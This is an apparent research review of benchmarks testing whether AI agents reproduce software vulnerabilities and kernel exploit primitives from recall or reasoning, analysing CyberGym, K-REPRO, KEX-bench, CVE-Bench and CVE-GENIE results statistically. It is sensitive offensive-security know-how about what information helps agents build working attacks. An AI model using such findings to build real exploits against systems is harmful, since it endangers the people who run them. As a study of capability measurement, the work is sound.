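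The choice of formula makes little difference for K-REPRO, where the textbook version gives an interval of −13 to +26 points for the stronger model. For GPT-4.1, it gives 0 to +8, which is borderline significant. We give this little weight because one borderline result among several comparisons is unsurprising. Still, it shows that reading p = 0.13 as a finding that GPT-4.1 remembers nothing would be misleading.

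Some of the uncertainty comes from agents not always getting the same result twice. When Pu and colleagues reran GPT-5.1 Codex Max on all 100 flaws, its success rate fell from 56% to 52%, and the outcome changed for 18 flaws. The gap at the cutoff is small by comparison, since it would close if the older group had about 30 successes instead of 34. The published comparison of older and newer flaws uses only the first run.

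### What the successes after the cutoff show

With samples this small, the difference between success rates on older and newer vulnerabilities is a poor measure of recall, but the success rate on newer ones is informative by itself. If no exploit for them was in the training data and the agent could not look one up, every success on them is exploit reasoning as defined here.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 22 of 42 kernel flaws disclosed after its training cutoff (52%, with a 95% interval of 38% to 67%). It had the patch and only had to crash the kernel, not take control of it. Even so, this is strong evidence that a model can do a substantial part of exploit development without having seen the answer.

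The number of attempts also gives little sign of recall. We might expect an agent that remembered a PoC to get it right the first time. GPT-5.1 Codex Max succeeded with its first compiled program on six flaws, three of them disclosed after the cutoff. GPT-5.1 Codex did so on ten, three of them also disclosed after the cutoff. If these first-try successes were distributed at random, about 2.5 and 4.2 of them, respectively, would involve newer flaws, so they are not noticeably concentrated among the older ones.

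CyberGym's newer group of vulnerabilities is a less reliable measure of reasoning because agents may have been able to look up PoCs online during a run. Wang and colleagues describe an example run in which the agent installed a missing tool, which normally requires a network connection. Online lookup could also have reduced the performance gap between older and newer vulnerabilities, since an agent that can look up a PoC doesn't need to remember it.

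If an agent succeeds on a vulnerability disclosed after its model's training cutoff, that can show recall was unnecessary in that case. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing*, used GPT-4o to prepare inputs for a fuzzer, a program that searches for crashes by varying inputs at random. They worried that the model was relying on memory, so they tried CVE-2024-34459, which became public in May 2024, after the October 2023 cutoff they give for GPT-4o. The system triggered the bug in 941 seconds. The fuzzer contributed to this result, and one success doesn't show how much memory had helped with the older bugs in the study.

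### Which date should researchers use?

The relevant date for recall is when the first exploit or write-up appeared. CyberGym instead uses the disclosure date, SEC-bench uses the CVE reservation date, and K-REPRO uses the patch submission date. KEX-bench, the set of Linux and Windows kernel tasks described earlier, uses the CVE's publication date.

K-REPRO's choice to date flaws by their patches matters because KernelCTF releases write-ups and exploit code only after a grace period. If developers patched a flaw in August 2024 and the write-up appeared in November, the study would count the flaw as older than the September cutoff, even though the write-up could not have been in the model's training data. The 55-day wait for the CVE-2024-1086 exploit creates the same problem.

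Dating a flaw by when its CVE number was reserved can put it on the wrong side of the cutoff in either direction. A number may be reserved weeks before the flaw becomes public, as happened with CVE-2024-21626. But many of SEC-bench's flaws began as public bug reports, some of which include a PoC. If a reporter posted a PoC in July and the number was reserved in October, the training data of a model with an August or September cutoff could include the PoC, yet the study would place the flaw after the cutoff.

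Both mistakes tend to shrink the gap. For example, suppose recall raises success by 20 points whenever an exploit was in the training data, but only half of the "older" flaws had one by the cutoff. The average gap is then 10 points. K-REPRO could not reliably detect a gap of that size, so a study like it could easily find "no significant difference" even if the model often relied on memory.

Models may never have had much to recall about many of the flaws in CyberGym. The reference PoCs are input files that OSS-Fuzz generates automatically. They range from a few bytes to more than a megabyte, and about two thirds are longer than 100 bytes. A model is far more likely to remember a blog post explaining an attack than the contents of such a file. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that the reasoning needed to reproduce these flaws is not publicly available for training. If they are right, that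 helps explain why they found no clear gap, but it also means we can learn little from their result about famous vulnerabilities with published exploits. K-REPRO is a better test in this respect, because many of its flaws have public write-ups and exploit code.

A clear gap would not prove recall either, because other effects could produce one. A model is more likely to have trained on the source code, documentation and discussion surrounding an older flaw, even if it has never seen an exploit for it. Under the definition used here, an agent that benefits from such general knowledge is reasoning, but the benefit would still widen the gap in a before-and-after comparison.

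### Cutoffs are not sharp

The training cutoff is also hard to date exactly, because developers often publish only the month. Jang and colleagues, who built KEX-bench, list an exact day for three OpenAI models but only a month for the models from Anthropic and Google. They found no official date for Kimi K2.5. For the models with only a month, they left out any CVE published in that month, which is sensible but reduces an already small sample.

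Studies sometimes report different training cutoffs for the same model. Lee and colleagues put GPT-4o's cutoff in September 2023, while Feng and colleagues say its training data were last updated in October. The one-month difference doesn't matter for a flaw disclosed the following May, but it could matter for SEC-bench, where moving a single vulnerability across the cutoff can change the result for a group of 15 by almost 7 percentage points.

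Models are also trained further after pretraining, the main phase, in which they learn from a huge body of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining and gives a single knowledge cutoff, June 2026. In general, material used in later training can be newer than the stated cutoff. It might include security exercises built from recent vulnerabilities, for instance, or text written by a more up-to-date model.

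A vulnerability is certain to be missing from a model's training only if its details became public after the model was finished. CyberGym does not meet this stricter standard, because the GPT-5 version that Wang and colleagues used is dated 7 August 2025, more than three months after the newest vulnerability in the benchmark. All 113 of GPT-5's "newer" cases could in principle have been included in its later training. There is no evidence that any were, but if some were, the gap would again look smaller than it should.

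### Why KEX-bench gave no combined rate

Combining results from many models may not make up for a shortage of newer vulnerabilities. KEX-bench has 16 combinations of agent, model and task in which the vulnerability is newer than the cutoff, but they involve only three different vulnerabilities.

Based on the counts for each model, one Windows flaw accounts for ten of the 16 combinations, because it is newer than every known cutoff and ten of the 11 pairings of agent and model have one. The other two flaws, one in Windows and one in Linux, account for three each. A combined success rate would therefore depend mostly on how hard that one Windows flaw is. Testing more models on it would add combinations but no more newer vulnerabilities.

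Thirteen of the 16 combinations involve Windows tasks, which would also distort the comparison. Without a PoC, the agents succeeded in 3 of 220 attempts at Windows tasks (1.4%) and 34 of 275 at Linux tasks (12.4%). If each combination had the average success rate for its platform, the newer group would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the whole benchmark. A reader could easily mistake that gap for evidence that the agents remembered older exploits.

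Jang and colleagues therefore published only the number of newer vulnerabilities for each model, which we think was right. The same caution applies to adding up the four CyberGym comparisons. They total 443 successes in 5,543 older cases (8.0%) and 32 in 485 newer ones (6.6%), but those 485 cases cover at most 142 different vulnerabilities.

### Do the results apply to current models?

The models in the CyberGym comparison solved about 2% to 12% of the benchmark. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, a summary of an OpenAI announcement, reports scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the standard GPT-5.5. By November 2026, 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) described scores above 80% as common on CyberGym and two older security benchmarks.

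The earlier comparison is therefore weak evidence about most of what current models can do. A model that scores 85.6% solves about 1,290 of the 1,507 vulnerabilities, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 180. The weaker models mostly succeeded on simpler tasks with short PoCs, where an agent least needs memory. If recall helps with harder tasks, the effect would not have shown up in a study of models that almost never solved them.

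A weak agent may also fail to use what its model remembers. For example, the model might remember which part of a file triggers a crash, but the agent may be unable to build a valid file around it. A more capable agent could turn the same partial memory into a working PoC. The agent running o4-mini also failed in a more basic way: it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation and never finished the task.

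Greater ability could also make recall less important. A model that can work out nearly every PoC from the code and the description would have succeeded without remembering the exploit, so those successes count as reasoning. An overall score above 80% is compatible with either possibility. K-REPRO's models are closer to current ones, since they reproduced about half of a difficult set of kernel flaws, but the intervals are too wide to settle the question for them either.

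The published version of CyberGym can no longer be used to test whether the newest models do better on vulnerabilities disclosed before their training cutoff. Its latest vulnerability dates from 21 April 2025, which is before the cutoffs of both GPT-5.4 (31 August 2025) and Claude Fable 5.1 (June 2026), so there is no post-cutoff group to compare. A new comparison needs vulnerabilities disclosed after those dates, and each new model with a later cutoff will make some of them unusable as post-cutoff cases.

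AI companies have been reporting results on harder tests than CyberGym. The four evaluations of cyber capabilities that Anthropic lists for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 include ExploitGym but not CyberGym. In ExploitGym, agents must carry out complete attacks on ordinary programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. OpenAI announced its latest security model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November 2026. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*, while GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 39.5%, according to Machine Heart. CyberGym's results may not hold for such tests, because people are more likely to have published explanations of complete attacks than of crashes found by a fuzzer.

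## How much does a public exploit help, and what does that comparison measure?

A before-and-after comparison uses dates to guess what a model's training data could have included. Researchers can also look at the exploits themselves, in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can compare agents' success on vulnerabilities that have a public exploit with their success on those that don't. Or they can test each vulnerability twice, once with an exploit provided to the agent and once without.

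Sorting vulnerabilities by whether they have a public exploit can in principle detect recall, because a model can only remember an exploit that someone has published, but the two groups may not be equally hard. Testing an agent on the same vulnerabilities with and without an exploit in its prompt keeps the difficulty fixed, but it measures how much the supplied exploit helps, not what the model remembers.

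KEX-bench is a good example of supplying and withholding an exploit. Hardly anyone has tried sorting.

### How KEX-bench works

Jang and colleagues built the benchmark's 45 tasks from 20 Linux and 20 Windows kernel flaws. Some Linux flaws provide more than one task, so there are 25 Linux tasks and 20 Windows tasks. Each task requires an exploit primitive, a building block that attackers combine into a full attack. On Linux, the agent must find out where the kernel sits in memory (nine tasks), make the kernel jump to a chosen address (six), read a protected piece of kernel memory (six) or overwrite one (four). In every Windows task, the agent must write a chosen value to a chosen kernel address. A crash earns no credit, and a separate program checks the result against a target that changes with each run.

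The agent works on an isolated virtual machine, where it can compile and run programs, inspect the kernel with a debugger, and read the source code on Linux or decompiled drivers on Windows. The researchers disabled web search and stopped each run after 200 tool calls on Linux or 300 on Windows. In both conditions the agent gets a description of the flaw, the security patch and the goal, and in one it also gets a reference proof of concept (PoC).

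Jang and colleagues tested three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with eight models, in 11 pairings. Each pairing tried each task once without a PoC and once with one, for 495 attempts in each condition.

| Agent and model | Linux, no PoC (of 25) | Linux, PoC (of 25) | Windows, no PoC (of 20) | Windows, PoC (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 19 | 0 | 5 |
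| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a PoC, successes across all pairings rose from 37 of 495 attempts (7.5%) to 113 of 495 (22.8%). On Linux they rose from 34 to 80 of 275, and on Windows from 3 to 33 of 220.

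The 495 attempts repeat the same 45 tasks, so we can't treat them as independent tests. It is easier to analyse a single pairing, such as Claude Code with Opus 4.6. McNemar's test compares two sets of results on the same cases, using only the tasks whose outcome changed. If the PoC made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. With a PoC, this pairing solved nine more Linux tasks than without one and failed only two, so at most two outcomes can have changed for the worse. The p-value is therefore between 0.004 (nine gains and no losses) and 0.022 (11 gains and two losses). On Windows, the same calculation gives 0.016 to 0.039, so luck is an unlikely explanation for either improvement.

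Smaller gains are harder to trust. Codex with GPT-5.4 solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 Linux tasks in five repeat runs, all with a PoC. Since identical runs can differ by five tasks, a rise from one to three is weak evidence that the PoC helped. The researchers did not repeat any of the runs without a PoC.

### What does the gain measure?

An agent given a proof of concept (PoC) that triggers the vulnerability has less to discover, but it still has to turn the PoC into the particular primitive that the task requires. The gain from having a PoC is the difference between how well an agent adapts one and how well it builds an attack from the description and patch.

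The PoC seems to supply more than a way to reach the bug. Without one, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 caused a kernel fault or a memory-error report on 21 of the 25 Linux tasks but solved only 14. It triggered neither on four of the 11 tasks it failed. With a PoC it solved at least nine of those 11, including at least five on which it had already triggered a fault or report by itself. A PoC can also show which objects in memory matter and in what order things must happen, which an agent still needs to know after it has crashed the kernel.

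Some of the gain probably comes from saved effort. Both conditions had the same limit on tool calls, so an agent with a PoC could spend more of its calls on the later stages. Even with a PoC, 16% of the failed runs on Windows and 9% of those on Linux had used at least 90% of their calls. The researchers reran five failed Windows tasks with a limit of 600 calls and instructions to persist, and one succeeded, at call 317. Agents might depend less on the PoC if the limit were higher, but the study did not test this.

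The gain from a PoC also depends on the software around the model. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 more Linux tasks with a PoC in Claude Code, but only six more in OpenCode. On the ten tasks that only Claude Code solved with a PoC, OpenCode made about twice as many tool calls but reached the final check on only five. Since the model and its memory were the same in both, we can't treat the size of the gain as a measure of what the model remembers.

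### What does the gain tell us about recall?

A model that isn't given a PoC may still remember one, so Jang and colleagues say the condition without a PoC is "not a decontaminated split". This is a serious concern for the Linux tasks because Google's security research repository has full exploits for at least 16 of the 20 Linux flaws, and nearly all 20 flaws became public before the models' training cutoffs.

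A large gain is still informative, because a PoC in the prompt should add little if the model already remembers an equivalent one and can use it reliably. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code solved 7 Linux tasks without the PoC and 19 with it. This suggests that for about half of the tasks, it didn't remember a PoC it could use, and it evidently couldn't work one out within the limit either.

A model may know an attack without being able to produce it reliably. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) tested automated attack systems on a known flaw in the Apache web server. The model, DeepSeek V3.2, could construct the right attack by itself but did so inconsistently, and a supplied collection of proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs) provided crucial guidance. A PoC in the prompt could also cue a model to reproduce the rest of an exploit from its training data, in which case part of the gain would be recall.

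An agent may fail even when it is given a complete exploit. In a separate exercise, Jang and colleagues gave Claude Code with Opus 4.6 the published exploits for 16 Linux flaws and asked it to build benchmark tasks from them. It produced a working primitive for 10 of the flaws but matched only 9 of the 20 tasks the researchers had built by hand. The exercise was harder than an ordinary KEX-bench task because the agent also had to set up the test environment. Still, if an agent can struggle to convert an exploit it can read, its failure without a PoC doesn't prove that its model wasn't trained on one.

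A small gain is more ambiguous. The model may have remembered the exploit, it may have been able to work it out, or the agent may have been unable to use the PoC. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 solved nothing in either condition, and the obvious explanation is that it couldn't use the PoC. That is also the obvious explanation for CVE-2023-4004, a Linux flaw that no pairing exploited with or without a PoC. In one run without a PoC, Opus 4.6 learned to trigger that bug reliably but used all 200 calls without getting the required address.

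The success rate without a PoC sets a firmer upper limit on recall than the gain from adding one, because that rate includes any successes that came from recall. On the Windows tasks, recall can account for at most 1.4 percentage points on average, even though nearly all of those flaws were public before the models' cutoffs. For Opus 4.6 on Linux, the limit is 56 points, which is too high to rule out much.

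### Has anyone sorted results by public exploits?

No published study appears to sort agents' results by whether an exploit is in Exploit-DB (a public archive), in Metasploit (a toolkit of ready-made attacks) or on GitHub. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) is the closest large study. It describes CVE-GENIE, a team of agents that sets up vulnerable software and reproduces the attack using the CVE's public record. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025.

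Ullah and colleagues report success for the 25 most common types of flaw, separating CVEs with a PoC in the security advisory (the public notice about the flaw) from those without one. Their figures add up to 178 successes in 319 cases with a PoC (56%) and 117 in 271 without one (43%). The success rate was higher with a PoC for 18 of the 24 types that had cases in both groups.

According to the researchers, all 841 CVEs are newer than the training cutoffs of o3 and o4-mini, the models they used. If so, recall can't explain the 13-point gap. CVE-GENIE reads the advisory and passes any PoC to its agents, so only the group with public PoCs gets that help. The gap could reflect the help or a difference in difficulty between the two groups. A similar gap on older vulnerabilities therefore wouldn't be enough to show recall.

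We should also be cautious about the gap itself, because other figures in the paper imply the opposite. Ullah and colleagues write that about 49% of the 841 CVEs had no PoC in their advisory, and that 231 of the 428 they reproduced had none. These figures imply a success rate of about 56% without a PoC and 46% with one. If each CVE appears only once in the breakdown by type, both sets of figures can be right only if the success rate on CVEs outside that breakdown was about 81% without a PoC and 17% with one. Such a large reversal is hard to believe, so one of the counts is probably wrong.

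Ullah and colleagues also withheld material from CVE-GENIE on 15 CVEs that it had reproduced consistently, so its score could not rise. Without the advisory and PoC, it reproduced 11 of the 15. With the advisory but without the patch, it reproduced ten. Advisories also list details such as software versions, and the researchers attribute most of the failures without advisories to setting up and checking the software, which has little to do with writing the exploit.

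In one example, removing the PoC still left part of the answer available. The patch for CVE-2024-4340, a flaw in a Python library, included a test that closely resembled the PoC in the advisory, and the agent worked from that test. Researchers who withhold a PoC but supply the patch should check whether the patch contains a similar test.

Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025), in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, deliberately chose some CVEs with public proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs) and some without. Their system, which could search the web, reproduced 71 of 102, and 48 of those 71 had a PoC. Their list of the 31 failures does not mark which ones had a PoC, so we can't calculate a success rate for either group. A public exploit did not guarantee success. The system failed on Log4Shell, which has many public exploits, because it could not set up the vulnerable software.

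Lotfi and colleagues report that successful cases with a PoC needed fewer rounds of revision on average than those without one. But at least 14 of the 48 successful cases with a PoC are flaws in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and by our count these took an average of 2.8 rounds. Without TensorFlow, both groups average between about 4.5 and 5 rounds. The apparent benefit of a PoC may mostly reflect how easy the TensorFlow flaws were.

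*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) sorted 603 of the CVE-GENIE vulnerabilities by EPSS, a score that estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw within 30 days. The score reflects whether exploit code exists, but not whether it works. The system triggered about 68% of the vulnerabilities whether their scores were high or low. This is only weak evidence about how much public exploits help, because the score also depends on many other things and the system's agents consult exploit databases. The agents also attack small applications that the system generates around the vulnerable package, which removes much of the difficulty of attacking real software.

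### Why are vulnerabilities with public exploits different?

People publish the exploits they manage to write, so vulnerabilities with public exploits may be easier to exploit than the rest. They may also be in better-known software, whose code and documentation appear more often in training data. Either difference would raise an agent's success rate on these vulnerabilities even if its model had never seen the exploits. Some vulnerabilities without a public exploit may be impossible to exploit in practice, which would lower the success rate on that group. Testers can avoid this last problem by requiring a working reference exploit for every vulnerability, as KEX-bench does, but they may then have few cases left without a public exploit.

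The type of flaw also affects the comparison. In CVE-GENIE's results, the advisory included a PoC for 94 of 142 cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in other people's browsers, but for none of the ten use-after-free flaws. CVE-GENIE reproduced 46% of the cross-site scripting flaws and 30% of the use-after-free flaws, so a simple comparison of flaws with and without a PoC would partly measure the difference between these types.

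Even a comparison within one type can mislead, as the cross-site scripting results show.

| Cross-site scripting flaws | Success with a PoC | Success without a PoC |
|---|---|---|
| All software | 46% (43 of 94) | 46% (22 of 48) |
| Web applications | 48% (34 of 71) | 36% (10 of 28) |
| Libraries and frameworks | 60% (9 of 15) | 67% (12 of 18) |

Among web applications, the success rate was 12 points higher with a PoC, although the PoC seems to make no difference overall. The gap disappears in the overall figures because libraries were easier to reproduce and made up 38% of the group without a PoC, compared with 16% of the group with one. The samples are small and the difference among web applications could be chance, but the figures show how an uneven mix of targets can hide an effect as well as create one.

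Severity and age could also distort the comparison, because people write more exploits for serious flaws and have had more time to write them for older ones. Shaikh found that the success rate stayed near 68% across bands of CVSS, the standard severity score, so severity alone may not matter much, at least with simplified targets. Age is harder to account for, because a model is also likely to have read more about an older flaw, apart from any exploit for it.

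The bias can also work against vulnerabilities with public exploits. Linux kernel flaws are hard to exploit, but Google's KernelCTF programme has published exploits for many of them. In a mixed set of vulnerabilities, these hard cases would all be in the group with public exploits and could hide an advantage from recall.

### How reliable is the label "no public exploit"?

"No public exploit" often means only that the researchers did not find one. CVE-GENIE looks for advisories and PoCs among the links in the CVE entry, so it could easily miss an exploit on an unlinked blog or GitHub page. Rohlf found exploits for 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities in the first GPT-4 study by following such links, but that won't always work.

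The opposite error is also common, because many published PoCs don't work. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), people with security experience tried to reproduce 150 randomly chosen CVEs that had PoC reports. They reproduced 42 directly from the initial reports and 118 in total after further work, but could not reproduce the other 32 (21%). Lee and colleagues cite research that found hundreds of fake or malicious PoCs on GitHub.

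Both errors shrink the gap between the groups. Suppose a usable public exploit raises an agent's success rate by *d* points. Let *a* be the share of the "public exploit" group that has no usable exploit, and *b* the share of the "no public exploit" group that has one after all. If the groups are otherwise alike, then

observed gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × *d*

This example takes *a* as 21%, the figure from the reproduction study, and *b* as 20%, an invented figure. A true effect of 20 percentage points would then appear as a gap of about 12 points. A study would need roughly three times as many vulnerabilities to detect the smaller gap as reliably.

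The label can also go out of date, partly because exploits written by AI get published. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the National Vulnerability Database accepted 14 PoCs written by language models and Exploit-DB accepted nine. Someone searching today might find those PoCs and wrongly conclude that an older model could have remembered them.

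## What happens when the description is removed or degraded?

An agent with no exploit to copy usually still gets a description of the flaw, and often the patch too. Researchers can withhold these, or make them vaguer or wrong, and test the agent on the same vulnerabilities again. Success rates usually fall, which shows that agents depend on what testers tell them, but it is much harder to tell from the drop whether they remember exploits.

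### CyberGym's four levels of information

CyberGym lets testers vary the information in steps. Wang and colleagues ran the OpenHands agent with GPT-4.1 at all four levels.

| Level | What the agent gets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vulnerable code | 3.5% |
| 1 | The same, plus a description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | The same, plus a crash trace | 13.1% |
| 3 | The same, plus the patch and the patched code | 17.1% |

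The crash trace lists the functions, files and line numbers involved when the reference PoC crashes the program.

Adding the description multiplied GPT-4.1's success rate by 2.7, and adding both the trace and the patch multiplied it by another 1.8. In one example run, the description named the faulty function, and the agent began by searching the code for that name. The median program in CyberGym has about 390,000 lines of code, so knowing the function's name saves a lot of searching.

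These descriptions are better than many that an attacker would find. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write them by rephrasing the developers' notes on each patch, and they dropped vulnerabilities whose notes had too little detail about, for example, the flaw's location or cause. With vaguer descriptions, the gap between levels 0 and 1 would probably be smaller.

Part of the gap also comes from the scoring. At level 0 the agent may look for any flaw, but it fails if the flaw it finds is still present in the patched version, because its input then crashes both versions. Across all the experiments, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed both versions.

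Comparable results for newer models are scarce. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst, reports that several companies now claim more than 90% at level 1, but most published results still cover only that level. At 90%, adding a crash trace or patch can't raise the score much, so comparing level 1 with level 0 would be most informative for these models. The successor benchmark *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) is closer to level 0 because it tests discovery, PoC writing and patching together.

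### Removing the explanation but keeping the patch

K-REPRO, the system that reproduces Linux kernel flaws from their patches, normally gives its agent the developer's commit message, which explains the code change. Pu and colleagues reran the system on all 100 flaws without these messages. The agent could still see which code the patch changed, so it knew roughly where the flaw was, but it had to work out what was wrong and how to trigger it.

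GPT-5.1 Codex Max's success rate fell from 56% to 39%, and GPT-5.1 Codex's fell from 47% to 36%. By comparison, removing the debugger lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max's rate by one percentage point and did not change GPT-5.1 Codex's.

Pu and colleagues also sorted the messages by how much they revealed. The table shows how many flaws each model reproduced. We calculated the counts for the condition without messages from the changes Pu and colleagues report.

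| Commit message | Flaws | Codex Max, with message | Codex Max, without | Codex, with message | Codex, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mention a bug that can be triggered | 13 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Mentions one but not how to trigger it | 79 | 44 | 29 | 38 | 28 |
| Explains how to trigger it | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 56 | 39 | 47 | 36 |

Removing the messages lowered both models' scores by 25 percentage points on the flaws with the most informative messages, by 19 and 13 points on the middle group, and by almost nothing on the flaws with the least informative messages. We would expect this pattern if the agents were using the content of the messages, but the groups at either end are tiny, and the 25-point fall is only two flaws out of eight.

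With the messages, Codex Max reproduced 46%, 56% and 75% of the flaws in the three groups. Sorting alone could not show whether the rates rose because of the messages or because the flaws with detailed messages were easier. In the rerun without the messages, the rates were 46%, 37% and 50%. The steady rise disappeared, so the messages themselves probably caused much of it.

The instructions given to the agent may have exaggerated the effect. Pu and colleagues told the agent not to retrieve or "infer" the missing messages, to stop it from looking them up in the code's history. An agent that took this literally might not have tried to work out what the patch was for.

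### Why compare each flaw with itself?

Both conditions used the same 100 flaws, so we can pair the results. For GPT-5.1 Codex Max, they look like this:

| | Reproduced without message | Not reproduced without message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced with message | 33 | 23 | 56 |
| Not reproduced with message | 6 | 38 | 44 |
| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

The outcome was the same in both conditions for 71 flaws, so McNemar's test, used above for KEX-bench, considers only the other 29. If losses and gains are equally likely, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 23 to 6 is

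p = 2 × [C(29, 0) + C(29, 1) + … + C(29, 6)] / 2²⁹ = 2 × 621,616 / 536,870,912 ≈ 0.002

The sum is the number of ways to get six or fewer gains among 29 changes, and the factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. GPT-5.1 Codex reproduced 18 flaws only with the message and seven only without it, which gives p ≈ 0.04.

If we ignored the pairing and compared the totals with Fisher's exact test, as if the two conditions had used different sets of flaws, the p-values would be about 0.02 and 0.15, and the weaker model's fall would no longer be statistically significant. Pairing helps because kernel flaws vary greatly in difficulty, and using the same flaws in both conditions rules out the possibility that one condition happened to get the harder ones. For Codex Max, the 95% interval for the fall is about 7 to 27 percentage points with pairing, compared with about 3 to 31 without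 it.

Pairing doesn't remove the variation between identical runs. When Pu and colleagues repeated the Codex Max test with the messages, 18 outcomes changed, of which 11 were losses and seven were gains. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.48 for that split, which is consistent with no real difference between the runs. But since that many outcomes can change without the messages being removed, many of the 29 changes above are probably ordinary variation too, and we can't tell whether the message made the difference for any particular flaw. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Measured against the repeat run's 52%, removing the messages lowered the rate by 13 points instead of 17.

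### When any flaw in the application counts

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 web vulnerabilities rated critical, with and without descriptions of them. Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier GPT-4 studies, and OpenAI has since used the benchmark in its own testing. In the one-day setting, the agent got the vulnerability's description from the National Vulnerability Database. In the zero-day setting, it got only the application's address, any instructions needed to use it, and a list of eight outcomes that counted as success, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator.

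The best result with GPT-4o was 13% without the description and 25% with it, or about five and ten of the 40 vulnerabilities. (The paper's introduction gives 13% as the best one-day result, meaning with the description, but its results section and conclusion use the figures above.) These results are for a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

The two figures are also weak evidence that the description helped. They may come from different agents, since Zhu and colleagues tested three. Even if one agent produced both, and it exploited five more vulnerabilities with the description and lost none, McNemar's test would give p = 0.06. The drop without the description is much smaller than the drop from 87% to 7% in the first GPT-4 study.

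One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better without the description when it had five attempts. Its logs showed that it had found easier flaws than the ones described. For one payroll application, it logged in as administrator through a flaw in the login form, while the CVE concerned a different page. CVE-Bench counts this as a success because the agent achieved one of the eight outcomes, so a description can steer an agent away from an easier target. CyberGym is much stricter at level 0, so a drop in its score partly reflects the difficulty of finding one particular flaw.

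Memory of the exploits probably contributed little to the results. The 40 CVEs date from May and June 2024, at least seven months after the cutoffs that other researchers give for GPT-4o. If the description helped, it probably supplied information the model had never seen.

*A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* found a much larger effect from adding information to the description. Models produced a working PoC for 8% of vulnerabilities with the description alone, and for 38% to 54% when they also had the patch, relevant code and navigation details. Because the description identifies the flaw, a model that could reliably recite the published attack could have done so from the description alone. The 8% success rate therefore limits how much the models can have recalled in that condition.

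### What does a fall in success mean?

A description directs the agent to the right place to look and may include facts that the attack requires. It can also trigger recall of something in the model's training data. Removing the whole description removes all three kinds of help, so the size of the drop in the agent's success rate doesn't show which kind mattered.

As in the first GPT-4 study, we expect success to fall when the description is removed or degraded, whether the agent works out exploits or remembers them. A model might have memorised a published exploit but fail to identify the flaw in the program it is testing.

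An agent that succeeds without a description may still be remembering the exploit. It can often see the software's name and version, which may be enough for it to recall a famous flaw. For example, an agent that finds an old version of Log4j, the logging library affected by Log4Shell, probably knows what to try without being told.

Comparing the effect of removing the description on vulnerabilities from before and after the training cutoff could help separate recall from reasoning. Removal should reduce performance less on the older vulnerabilities if models recognise those flaws from the code, and more if the description triggers the memory. Either pattern would be a reason to suspect recall, though the two effects could also cancel out.

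CyberGym's results for GPT-4.1 allow a rough version of this comparison. On vulnerabilities from before the cutoff, the model's success rate fell from 9.7% with the description to about 3.5% without it, a drop of 6.2 percentage points. On the 142 newer ones, the number of successes fell from eight to five, a drop of 2.1 points. The description therefore seems to have helped more with older flaws, as we would expect if it triggered memories. But the difference between the two drops has a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +9 points and depends heavily on a handful of newer cases, so we wouldn't conclude anything from it without a larger sample. Pu and colleagues could make the same comparison with their existing data, since they know which of the 100 kernel flaws are newer than the cutoff.

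### Partial and misleading descriptions

Testers can learn more by changing only one part of the description. The best changes remove something that would help a model remember the exploit but wouldn't help it work the exploit out.

| Change to the description | Result that would suggest memory |
|---|---|
| Remove the CVE number and product name, keep the technical content | Success falls |
| Paraphrase it without changing the facts | Success falls |
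| Give only the CVE number | Success is higher than with no description |
| Replace one true detail with a false one | The agent uses the true detail, although it could not have found it during the test |

The CVE number is particularly useful for testing memory because it contains no technical information about the flaw. If an agent that cannot look anything up does better with the number than without it, the model must be remembering something, though possibly only the public description and not an exploit.

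Removing the product's name achieves little if the name appears throughout the source code. Paraphrasing the description can show that a model depends on exact wording, but a model that has learned a flaw well will recognise it in any wording. CyberGym's descriptions are already paraphrases, so its high scores at level 1 do not depend on the original wording being in the prompt, though models could still be recalling the flaws themselves.

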